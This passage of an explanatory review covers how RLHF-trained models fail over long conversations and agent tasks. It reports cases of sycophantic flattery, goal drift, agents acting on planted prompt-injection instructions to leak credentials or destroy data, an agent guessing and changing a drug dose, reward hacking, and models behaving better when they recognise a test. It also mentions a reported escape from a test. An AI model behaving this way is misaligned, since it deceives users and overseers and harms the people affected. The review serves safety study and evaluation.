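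Repeated runs of the same task give more information about how the risk changes during it. In the example, two attempts at the same twenty-minute task both succeed 41% of the time, exactly as often as one attempt at a forty-minute task. Zhao shows that the two rates are equal for any mixture of easy and hard tasks if the risk is constant within each task. If two short attempts both succeed more often than one attempt of twice the length, the risk is neither constant nor falling.

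On an older release of METR's data, the estimates for all five leading models suggested that the risk was neither constant nor falling. On a newer release, three of five did, and none of ten did when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The method also assumes that hard tasks are equally common at every length, and that a long task is like a short one continued. It is therefore still unclear whether risk rises or falls within a task.

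Dependence between runs also loosens the testing bound. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian, who found that repeated attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Suppose a developer's 3,000 clean trials consist of 100 attempts at each of 30 tasks. If an agent always passes or always fails a given task, the 3,000 trials count as only 30, and the bound on the share of tasks it fails is about 10% instead of 0.1%.

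### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A failure rate can also be misleading because an agent's mistakes take it into situations that neither its training nor its tests covered. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analysed this problem for policies trained to copy an expert's recorded actions.

Suppose an agent learns to fill in tax returns from recordings of an accountant who never opens the wrong form. In situations the accountant encounters, the agent makes a mistake in 0.1% of steps. But the recordings don't show how to recover after opening a wrong form, so in the worst case every remaining step is wrong. A 100-step return then contains about 5 wrong steps on average, instead of the 0.1 expected if mistakes didn't affect later steps. A 200-step return contains about 19, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps.

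If an agent can lose at most 1 point per step, its expected total loss over H steps exceeds the expert's by at most H² · ε, where ε is the agent's error rate in situations the expert reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that in some problems this gap does grow with the square of the number of steps, and propose a remedy called DAgger. The agent attempts the task, the expert records what they would have done in each situation the agent reached, and the agent trains on the old and new data together.

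If ε is instead the error rate in the agent's own situations, the extra cost is at most u · H · ε, where u is the most that one mistake can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If recovering from any wrong form cost the accountant at most 3 points, the extra cost of a 100-step return would be at most 0.3 points. If a mistake can't be undone, u can be as large as H, and the bound is quadratic in H again.

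Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that copying recordings can avoid quadratic growth even without the expert's further help. They study training that maximises the log-probability of the expert's actions, which is also how language models learn from text. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and one of the N policies under consideration matches the expert exactly. Then, with probability 1 − δ, the learned policy's average total reward falls short of the expert's by at most

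8R · log(2N/δ) / n

where R is the largest possible total reward and n is the number of recorded runs. The number of steps doesn't appear. With R = 1, 12 million policies and 10,000 recorded runs, the shortfall is at most 1.6% at 95% confidence, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand. If each step can earn up to 1 point, R equals H and the bound grows linearly.

The proof concerns the chance that a run departs from the expert's choices at any step. Until the first departure, the agent and the expert are in the same situations, so the calculation can follow either path. The result is compatible with the older one, which takes the error rate per step as given. When the same parameters handle every step, a longer recording contains more examples to learn from, so the error rate per step can fall as runs get longer.

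These conditions are hard to meet. When every step earns a reward and the expert sometimes acts differently in the same situation, the learner may need on the order of H² recorded runs. In one of Foster and colleagues' experiments, a network had to close brackets in the right order, and its shortfall grew with sequence length because longer sequences required a more complex policy. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that when no available policy matches the expert, next-token training can do worse than the best available policy by a factor that grows at least in proportion to H.

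These results apply most directly to supervised fine-tuning. The less favourable results are more relevant because the people who write the example answers are inconsistent and no model matches them exactly.

The reinforcement learning stage of RLHF is closer to DAgger, because the policy generates its own responses and so trains on its own mistakes. Single-response training does this only within a response. Methods such as REFUEL partly address this limitation by training on whole conversations.

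But RLHF has no expert to demonstrate the right action in each new situation. It relies on the reward model's scores, which may be least accurate in the unusual situations that follow a mistake. The u · H · ε bound could still apply if someone measured ε reliably in those situations. Foster and colleagues' bound depends on imitating recorded runs, so it doesn't apply to the reinforcement learning stage.

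### Filters around a trained model

After training a model, developers often add a filter that checks its outputs. In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) ask whether training and filtering together can reduce harm to exactly zero. They call a training method support-preserving if every response that had a positive probability before training still has one afterwards. RLHF and DPO are support-preserving unless developers set some probabilities to zero by hand.

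The paper's first theorem is that if harmful responses to a prompt had a positive total probability before training, and training multiplies their probabilities by positive factors, the total remains positive. This is true but doesn't show how large the total is. Language models also give almost any text a positive probability, however small, so the theorem applies to safe and dangerous models alike.

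Two further theorems concern filters with limited resources. The first assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most cryptography requires them. Under this assumption, Dutt and colleagues construct models in which harm depends on something like a secret key. No efficient filter for these models can come arbitrarily close to removing all harmful responses while leaving the rest untouched. In the second theorem, a filter that makes m statistical queries leaves a harmful share of at least order d/m in some cases, where d measures how complex the set of harmful responses is.

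Dutt and colleagues give only proof sketches, and the sketch for the second theorem ends with m/d instead of d/m. Even if both theorems are correct, they show only that no such filter works for every conceivable model, so a particular filter could still work well for a particular model.

They conclude from these theorems that every filter with a fixed number of queries lets some harm through. That can't be true of a filter that may replace any response with a standard refusal, because refusing everything lets no harm through. It can be true of a filter that must choose one of the model's own responses, but the remaining harm may be tiny. Suppose 1% of responses are harmful and the filter recognises them perfectly. With 16 responses to choose from, it fails only when all 16 are harmful, which happens with probability 10^−32. A real filter's mistakes in recognising harm would matter far more.

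Dutt and colleagues also tested filters on real models with adversarial prompts. With the simplest filter, the harmful share of the largest model's responses fell from 24% with one query to 12% with 16 and 9% with 64. They interpret this as levelling off above zero, but the share was still falling at the last measurement. They used keywords to classify responses as harmful, so some of the remaining 9% may have been harmless.

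Dutt and colleagues say they don't claim that alignment is impossible. Their results don't rule out failure rates too small to matter, filters that block uncertain cases, or methods that remove a dangerous ability from the model instead of making its use less likely.

### Rewards with extreme errors

The deletion example assumed a fixed reward gap of 5 points. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty may not restrain the policy at all if the reward model makes rare but extreme errors. The paper writes the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the reward model's error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

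Suppose that, under the reference policy, the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, so it exceeds a million once in 10^18 responses. A new policy produces such a response once in 100,000 responses and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Its average reward rises by at least 10, because 1/100,000 of a million is 10, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is only about 0.0003. Even rarer and larger errors would give the same gain with less KL divergence. At any fixed β, the policy can keep increasing its reward this way with almost no KL penalty, so no optimal policy exists.

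If the error instead exceeds t with probability e^−t, it is light-tailed, and raising its average by 10 requires a KL divergence of at least about 7.6. The KL penalty can therefore discourage such an increase.

The policy with the extreme errors is hardly more useful than the reference policy, since the two differ in only one response out of 100,000. It would also be hard to detect, because a test of 3,000 responses would include an extreme response only 3% of the time.

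However, actual training might never find such a policy. Reinforcement learning reinforces responses the policy has produced, and a response the reference policy writes once in 10^18 times will not come up by chance. Kwa and colleagues also note that many other policies earn high rewards, and that training could well lead to one of those.

Tests of two open reward models found no clear sign of heavy tails. One of them, Starling 7B, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 responses from a Llama model, although its scores for random text were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring text found only modest scores. A policy that used the best text found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 and gain only about 0.02 in reward. But the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and rewards for agents may have a different distribution, since some quantities an agent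 could be rewarded for, such as financial returns, are heavy-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the true value grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that it has no upper limit and that the true value and the error are light-tailed and independent of each other. Independence probably doesn't hold in practice. Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw true quality fall under heavy optimisation, and Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that errors depend on the true value. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

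A bounded reward, such as 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing, rules out the extreme case but not ordinary reward hacking. It can also leave out important differences between outcomes. For example, if a developer caps a trading agent's penalty for losses, the agent has no reason to avoid further losses once it reaches the cap.

### How rare is rare enough

An action can have a positive probability that is too small to matter. If the probability is 10^−20 per step, and a billion agents each take 10,000 steps a day, one of them will take that action about once in 27,000 years. A developer has no practical reason to reduce that probability to zero.

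It is hard to show that the rate is so low. Testing would take about 3 × 10^20 trials without a failure. Calculating the rate from the formula for the optimum would require knowing the reference probability and the reward model's score in every situation, including those it scores wrongly.

Checks outside the model can lower the risk without this knowledge. If a second program stops 99% of wrongful deletions, the chance that at least one gets through in 10,000 independent steps falls from 49% to 0.7%. This assumes the program's mistakes are unrelated to the reward model's. If both miss the same files, training will already have removed most of the deletions the program could catch, and the program will miss many of the rest.

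Limits that work without recognising harmful actions are more dependable, and the theorems about filters don't apply to them. Suppose the company's storage system keeps every deleted file for 30 days and the agent has no permission to change this. Anyone who notices a wrongful deletion within that time can undo it, however many the agent makes. The spending limit built into the trip agent's payment tool likewise holds even if the agent's mistakes are clustered or deliberate.

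Such limits are only as reliable as the software that enforces them, and a permission setting can't stop an agent from giving a customer bad tax advice. To limit such harms, the developer still depends on training to keep failures rare and on people to notice the mistakes.

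## Tests of trained models in long conversations and agent tasks

Tests of finished models measure how well behaviour trained largely on single responses holds up in long conversations and agent tasks. A model can become less competent, like the trip agent that booked a hotel whose front desk closed before the flight landed. It can also become less safe, for example by spending more than €900 without asking. These failures don't always occur together. A model that adds up badly late in a conversation may still refuse to help with a fraud, and an agent can complete a long task correctly while leaking a password.

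### The same task over several turns

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, gave models the same tasks either all at once or in pieces. One task is to write a database query that finds the stores with more products than average. In the split version, the user first asks for large stores, then suggests measuring size by the number of products, and later explains that "large" means above average. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn, choosing whichever fitted the conversation, so a model that asked a clarifying question could get an answer.

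The researchers ran about 600 instructions ten times on each of 15 models. Models lost 39% of their score on average when the instruction came in pieces. When the same pieces came as a list in a single message, models kept 95% of their score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. GPT-4.1's results were close to the average:

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
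|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Tool calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The scoring even favoured the conversations, because a model was graded on its best answer from any turn but had only one attempt when it was given a single message.

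Models could often still solve the tasks when the instructions came in pieces, but much less consistently. Their score in a good run (the 90th percentile) fell by about 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled, to about 50 points. A developer can usually make a model more consistent by lowering its temperature, which controls the randomness of its output. In the 2025 version of the paper, Laban and colleagues report that this cut GPT-4o's gap from 17.8 to 2.8 points with the original instructions, but left it at about 30 points with instructions in pieces.

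The models tended to answer too early, fill in missing details with guesses, and then rely on those guesses. Repeating the information helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received the list in a new conversation and 59.1 when it received the pieces one by one. A final message that repeated every piece raised the lower score to 76.6, closing just over half of the gap. The model then had everything it needed in one message, but its earlier wrong answers were still in the conversation. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to collect their requirements and start a new conversation.

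Preference training may be one reason the models answer too early. As in the router example, raters who see only the next response may prefer an answer over a clarifying question. But all 15 models were finished products, so the experiment can't separate preference training from other causes. *Found in Conversation* (2026) gives more direct evidence that training matters. Its method teaches a model to hold back in the early turns and then answer as if it had received the whole instruction in one message. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on instructions given in pieces from 44.7% to 71.7%. The paper calls this kind of failure "largely closeable", although it tested only about 100 instructions per task.

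Laban and colleagues call their experiment a stress test, but they think it probably underestimates the problem in real use. Although real users may give more information at once, they may also change their minds or never mention something important. Most of the conversations were under 8,000 tokens, so the loss doesn't require a long context. In a smaller experiment with two models, splitting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause it, though these instructions were more complicated than usual.

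### Newer models

Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onwards. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (2026), the loss shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. The real improvement may be smaller, because The Decoder describes the 33% figure as a comparison with the list in one message, and the original loss measured that way was about 36%.

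*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) extends the test to questions that require combining several facts. Its best model, 5.6 Luna, lost an average of 5.4 F1 points out of 100. F1 here measures how well an answer matches the correct one. The decline was significant in 28 of 35 combinations of search method and dataset, so letting the model look things up didn't solve the problem.

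Scores also fell in other tests, but the causes are less clear. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the second. The second question might be harder, a problem Laban and colleagues avoided by using the same task in both settings. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of conversations with tool use, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests, about 65% on the first follow-up and 68.6% on the second. The automated judge didn't see what the tools had returned for earlier requests, so it may have marked down correct answers that reused this information. The paper therefore doesn't attribute the decline to the conversation itself.

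### A model's own mistakes

During a long task, a model's earlier mistakes stay in its context, the text it reads before each output. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of these mistakes with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model is given a word and has to look up its number and add it to a running total.

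Of seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, all but the two smallest almost always got the first turn right. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made at least one error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, 86% of 15-turn runs would have contained no error.

Accuracy per turn fell as the runs got longer. Wrong totals carried over from earlier turns can't explain this, because a turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it already had. Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. With a fully correct history, the models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone had some effect. The more errors the history contained, the further accuracy fell. The researchers suggest that this happens because models are trained to predict likely text, and after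 many wrong answers another wrong answer is likely. Larger models were no less affected by earlier errors.

Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, were not affected by earlier errors. They could also carry out far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 could carry out over 2,100, and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. But reasoning didn't help in Laban and colleagues' conversations, where the models' main difficulty was missing information. The two reasoning models tested there, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote responses that were 33% longer on average, and longer responses tended to contain more guesses.

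Errors also build up in more realistic work. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models edit documents from 52 professional fields, including crystallography and music notation. After 20 interactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had corrupted 25% of the content on average. This is equivalent to losing 1.4% per interaction, but the loss came from rare, severe errors, which a user who checked only a few edits could easily miss.

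All these tests measure competence. An error such as a corrupted medical record can hurt someone, but the results don't show models doing things they had learned to refuse.

### Departing from an assigned goal

An agent can also act competently while pursuing the wrong goal. In the technical report *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) set the agent's goal, which was either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news articles and emails from stakeholders that pushed it towards the other goal without instructing it to switch.

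Arike and colleagues measured drift as the drop in the share of its budget that an agent invested in line with its goal, compared with the share it invested without this pressure. A drop from 80% to 60% gave a drift score of 0.2. With a system prompt that simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for those told to maximise profits. Describing the goal in the prompt as the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly for every model.

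In another test, agents had to build up the fund by maximising profits and then return to reducing emissions. The longer the first phase lasted, the more they drifted. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Arike and colleagues attribute drift partly to models continuing patterns in their context, which resembles Sinha and colleagues' explanation for repeated errors. The same tendency could make one improper action increase the chance of another, but neither experiment tested this.

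A high drift score doesn't necessarily mean that an agent behaved unsafely. Some of the emails came from the fund's own stakeholders, whom a human manager might reasonably listen to. The highest scores came from agents that gave up profits to reduce emissions, which many people wouldn't consider dangerous. All four models date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents.

### Attacks on agents

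Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawSafety*, tested safe conduct more directly by running five models as personal assistants with access to a user's files, email and the web. In each of the 120 test cases, the agent did ordinary professional work over up to 64 turns and came across a harmful instruction that an attacker had planted in a file of working procedures, an email or a web page. An attack counted as successful only if the agent fully completed the harmful action.

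| Model | All attacks | Web pages | Emails | Procedure files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 20.0% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% | 37.5% | 55.0% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.8% | 45.0% | 60.0% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 67.5% | 52.5% | 67.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.0% | 60.0% | 75.0% | 90.0% |

Every model resisted attacks from web pages better than attacks from the user's own working files. This difference makes sense because an agent has to follow some of those files to do its job, but even the safest model followed more than half of the instructions planted in them.

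No attack got Sonnet 4.6 to forward login credentials or take a destructive action, whereas GPT-5.1 did these things in 60–63% of cases. Wei and colleagues call Sonnet's result a hard boundary, but the evidence is limited. They ran each case three times and reported the majority result, so an attack that works in 20% of runs would count as successful only about 10% of the time. If the cases were split evenly among the five kinds of harm, each of Sonnet's two zero rates is based on only 24 cases. Even if those cases were a random sample, the true rate could be as high as 12%.

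The researchers refined the planted instructions against leading models until the instructions looked like ordinary work material. The rates therefore measure how often carefully designed attacks succeed, and harm in ordinary use should be much less frequent.

Wei and colleagues also ran Sonnet 4.6 in two other agent frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools). The attacks succeeded in 45.8% and 48.6% of cases, compared with 40.0% in the first framework. They conclude that safety depends on the framework as well as the model, which is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The percentages published for the other two frameworks can't come from the stated 40 cases per source of attack, though they could come from 24. With so few cases, even the larger difference, 8.6 points, could easily be due to chance.

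The paper's subtitle contrasts "safe" models with unsafe agents, but its main results compare agents only with each other. They don't include matching rates for the same models in chat, so they don't show how much safety is lost when a model starts using tools. To support the claim that safety is lost, Wei and colleagues cite other work, including a 2026 study by Cartagena and Teixeira, which found that a model can refuse a harmful request in its text while carrying it out through tool calls.

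### Safety training followed by helpfulness training

An agent can cause harm without any attacker. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) uses ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks, mostly legitimate requests that leave out something important. In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of the diabetes drug metformin for a patient but doesn't say how much larger. Qwen 2.5 7B found an order for 1,000 mg twice a day, guessed 1,500 mg and changed the record. It could have handled the request safely by asking about the dose, without refusing.

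One language model simulated the tools, and another rated each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. The run with the guessed dose got 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness.

Plaut trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Their developers had already given them safety training, yet one of the two evaluators gave them average safety scores of only 1.39 to 1.74. Like the other open models tested, they usually acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. The same evaluator gave GPT-4o mini a score of 1.54 and GPT-5 a score of 2.62. Earlier safety training seems to have carried over poorly to these tasks, while some newer models handle them much better. The test can't show which part of GPT-5's training made the difference.

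Plaut then trained the four models by DPO on comparisons of whole task runs. Studies of chat models had found that further training often weakens safety, so Plaut expected helpfulness training to undo most of the gains from safety training. To measure what remained, Plaut calculated

persistence = (S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help)

where S is the safety score after safety training followed by helpfulness training (both), helpfulness training alone (help) or safety training alone (safe). If the three scores were 2.34, 1.5 and 2.5 in that order, persistence would be 84%. This was the average Plaut found for both values of β tested, with results for individual models between 64% and 105%. All scores came from tasks the models hadn't trained on, rated by an evaluator that hadn't supplied their training labels.

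When the order was reversed, an average of only 11% of the helpfulness gains remained with β = 0.05, and 4% with β = 0.1. This asymmetry could mean that the helpfulness training was too weak to change much, which would be another explanation for the main result. Plaut doubts this but hasn't ruled it out.

Models that became safer also became less helpful, and a linear relationship between the two accounted for 77% of the variation across all the training configurations. Training on both goals at once only moved the models to another point on the same line, much as MOSAIC moved its three models towards one balance between caution and helpfulness. It was possible to do better on both, because the training data included runs in which an agent gathered the missing information and then acted, which typically earns top marks for both. But there were far fewer comparisons for the combined goal,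 so a larger dataset might have taught the models this behaviour.

Plaut ran no chat experiments, so the contrast with chat relies on earlier studies. In those studies, safety usually meant refusing harmful requests, and some found that even training on harmless data weakened refusals. Safety training can make models less helpful in chat too. Other researchers have found that refusals weaken in agents that search the web. The different result on ToolEmu may therefore reflect the kind of safety involved more than the number of steps, since asking before acting is a different behavior from refusing a harmful request.

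### Why safe behaviour may not transfer to new tasks

Agents sometimes learn to carry out new tasks but not to carry them out safely. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue that this can result from the nature of safety as well as from training methods. The safe way to do a task may depend on the task's details in a more complicated way than the unsafe way does.

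For example, suppose a drone has to fly to one of two points a metre apart, and there is a no-fly zone in the way. If the drone ignores the zone, the routes to the two points are almost the same. But the best safe route to one point may go round the left side of the zone and the best safe route to the other round the right, so a small change in the task requires a large change in behaviour.

The Lipschitz constant measures this sensitivity as the largest ratio between a change in the correct behaviour and the change in the task that caused it. Suppose a number from 0 to 1 describes each task, and the training tasks are 0.1 apart. The agent handles a new task by copying its behaviour from the nearest training task, which is at most 0.05 away. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, its behaviour is off by at most 0.05. With a constant of 20, it can be off by 1, and the agent would need about 20 times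 as many training tasks to guarantee an error of at most 0.05. If three numbers described each task, it would need about 8,000 times as many.

Slutzky and colleagues prove their result for a simple control problem in which the state changes by the rule

x_(t+1) = A·x_t + B·u_t + D·w_t

Here x is the state, u the agent's action and w a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The matrices A, B and D describe the system. Each task has its own matrix Q, which sets the penalties for different states, and large actions are also penalised. The best action is always K(Q)·x_t, so learning to handle new tasks means learning the function K. An agent that ignores safety maximises its average reward under random disturbances, while a safe agent maximises its reward under the worst disturbances within a fixed limit.

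Slutzky and colleagues prove that, under certain technical conditions, the Lipschitz constant of the safe K can be arbitrarily larger than that of the unsafe K, even if the agent has learned the safe behaviour perfectly on every training task. A Lipschitz constant describes the worst case, so the result doesn't show that an agent must fail on a new task. The correct behaviour might change sharply for only a few tasks, and, as they suggest, a better way of representing the tasks could make it easier to learn.

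They tested the idea on this control problem, on a small neural network flying a simulated quadcopter, and on a LLaMA-3.2 agent handling customer records. In each setting, they trained some agents to imitate a teacher that avoided or handled risks, and others to imitate a teacher that ignored them. Both kinds of teacher were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe kind was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks.

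The experiments measured how far an agent's outputs were from its teacher's. This isn't a direct measure of harm, because an agent could differ from a safe teacher and still be safe. Imitation is also closer to supervised fine-tuning than to RLHF, which can reward a safe action that no teacher demonstrated.

Plaut's models did become safer on new tasks, possibly because they learned a simple habit of asking the user before acting. This behaviour is almost the same whether the task involves a prescription or a full disk, so it should transfer easily. Finding out the right dose and then acting depends much more on the task, and Plaut's models failed to learn this kind of behaviour. If this explanation is right, developers can teach agents general caution more easily than they can teach them to be both safe and useful on unfamiliar tasks. Researchers could test this by checking whether the trained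 models also ask more questions when no information is missing.

### Tracing the results to RLHF

These tests rarely show what RLHF contributed, because any stage of a model's training could have caused its failures in a long conversation. To isolate the effect of preference training, researchers would have to test the same model immediately before and after that stage, on both short and long tasks. If the model improved by 20 points on single responses but only 5 on long tasks, they could conclude that most of the benefit hadn't carried over. Plaut's experiments come closest to this design, but they used DPO on small models that had already gone through preference training.

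Models may also recognise that they are being tested. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), which builds on Arike and colleagues' work, cites a 2025 paper whose title states that language models often know when they are being evaluated. This is a bigger problem for tests of conduct than for tests of competence, because a model that recognises a test can ask for permission more often than usual but can't make itself better at arithmetic.

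Suppose an agent recognises 80% of test runs as tests and misbehaves in 1% of those, but misbehaves in 10% of the runs it takes to be real. The test would show a rate of 2.8%, while the rate in real use would be 10%. More tests of the same kind would only estimate the 2.8% more precisely.

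## Reports from deployed and internally used systems

Companies sometimes publish accounts of model failures in their products or in internal use. Such an account shows that a failure can happen, but not how often. The company chooses which failures to describe, can't include those nobody noticed, and seldom says how many runs went well, so two reported failures could come from 200 runs or from 200,000.

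OpenAI has described several of its models' failures in detail, which makes them easier to study but doesn't show that its models fail more often than other companies' models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, for example, links to a report that Anthropic's Claude escaped a test and breached three companies.

### A flattering update to GPT-4o

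On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI started withdrawing it four days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o in the usual way, except that several reward signals scored each response. The signals measured whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed OpenAI's written rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec), and whether users liked it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened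 the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Individually harmless changes can add up. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the gap 0.4 points towards flattery. The frank answer is still ahead by 0.2 after two changes, but the third puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.2. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often, that third change takes the optimal policy at β = 0.1 from flattering 12% of the time to 88%.

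OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. Results were mostly good on the standard tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users and recorded their ratings, their choices between paired responses and how much they used ChatGPT. These users seemed to like it. But the update had trained the model partly on users' ratings, so good ratings were weak evidence that it had improved in other ways. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

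OpenAI doesn't blame the length of the tests in its longer account, but it came closer to doing so in its first explanation. The software developer Willison, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and didn't fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan every evening for a month and gets encouragement each time. They may click thumbs-up on thirty responses and then lose their savings, and no rating would record the combined effect of those responses.

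The flattery was visible in single responses, so OpenAI could have caught much of it by giving the model a few bad business plans and checking whether it praised them. Longer tests would have been most useful for effects that build up, such as a user's growing dependence on the model's approval.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when user ratings are good. It gave more weight to hands-on testing and planned an early trial phase for volunteers.

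The case is good evidence that rewarding user approval can go wrong in a product, as the experiments on sycophancy suggested, but weaker evidence about how much the thumbs-up signal contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. The system prompt may also have contributed. OpenAI's first fix was to change it, and Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker compared what he said were the prompts from before and after the withdrawal and found differences that could explain some of the flattery. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to train the same update without the thumbs-up signal and compare the two models, but its account includes no such comparison.

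Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that the behaviour clearly went against the company's approach, since its Model Spec has a section on avoiding sycophancy. A written rule changes a model's behaviour only to the extent that training rewards following it.

### Safeguards in long conversations

The GPT-4o update affected ordinary short exchanges, and OpenAI noticed within days. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), which followed reports of people using ChatGPT during acute crises, describes a failure that appears only later in a conversation. It says that safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but after many messages give an answer that its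 training was meant to prevent.

A longer conversation is more likely to contain an unsafe answer even if the rate of unsafe answers per turn stays constant. OpenAI's wording implies that this rate also rises as the conversation gets longer. OpenAI gave no rates and no length at which the problem begins, so outsiders can't tell how large the rise is.

OpenAI didn't explain the cause either. One possibility is that most of the conversations used in safety training are short, so the model is rarely trained to respond to a person in crisis after 200 messages. The model's own earlier messages may also make it more likely to keep agreeing with someone after hours of doing so, much as agents in the fund experiment continued the pattern of their earlier investments.

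ChatGPT also has safeguards outside the model, including classifiers that block responses identified as unsafe. OpenAI reported that the classifiers sometimes rate a message as less serious than it is. The classifier and the model could therefore fail on the same message, particularly if it sounds mild out of context.

OpenAI has since reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer undesirable responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, though OpenAI didn't break this figure down by conversation length. In a later update, OpenAI said it had begun moving sensitive conversations to safer models and reminding people to take breaks during long sessions.

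Another difficulty is that some risks, according to OpenAI, become clear only from a pattern within a long conversation or across several conversations. Suppose a user asks on Monday which shifts a former colleague works, asks on Wednesday where staff usually park, and complains on Friday that the colleague ruined his life. Each message gives little evidence of danger on its own.

For such cases, OpenAI developed safety summaries, which give the model relevant context from earlier. In a 2026 update, OpenAI reported that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm. Users had no meaningful preference between ordinary responses with and without the summaries.

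These percentages don't show how many unsafe responses remain. If they are relative gains, a 52% improvement could mean raising safe responses from 20% to about 30%, or from 60% to about 91%. The summaries can also introduce errors. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A false statement in a summary could affect every later response that relies on it.

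The summaries mainly help when the model lacks information. If the model still has the whole conversation and responds badly because it has drifted into agreeing with the user, a reminder may help less. Similarly, Laban and colleagues found that on ordinary tasks, a final message repeating all the instructions closed only about half of the gap.

### An agent that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described failures of an unreleased model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI let some employees use it under monitoring and found behaviour that its existing tests had missed.

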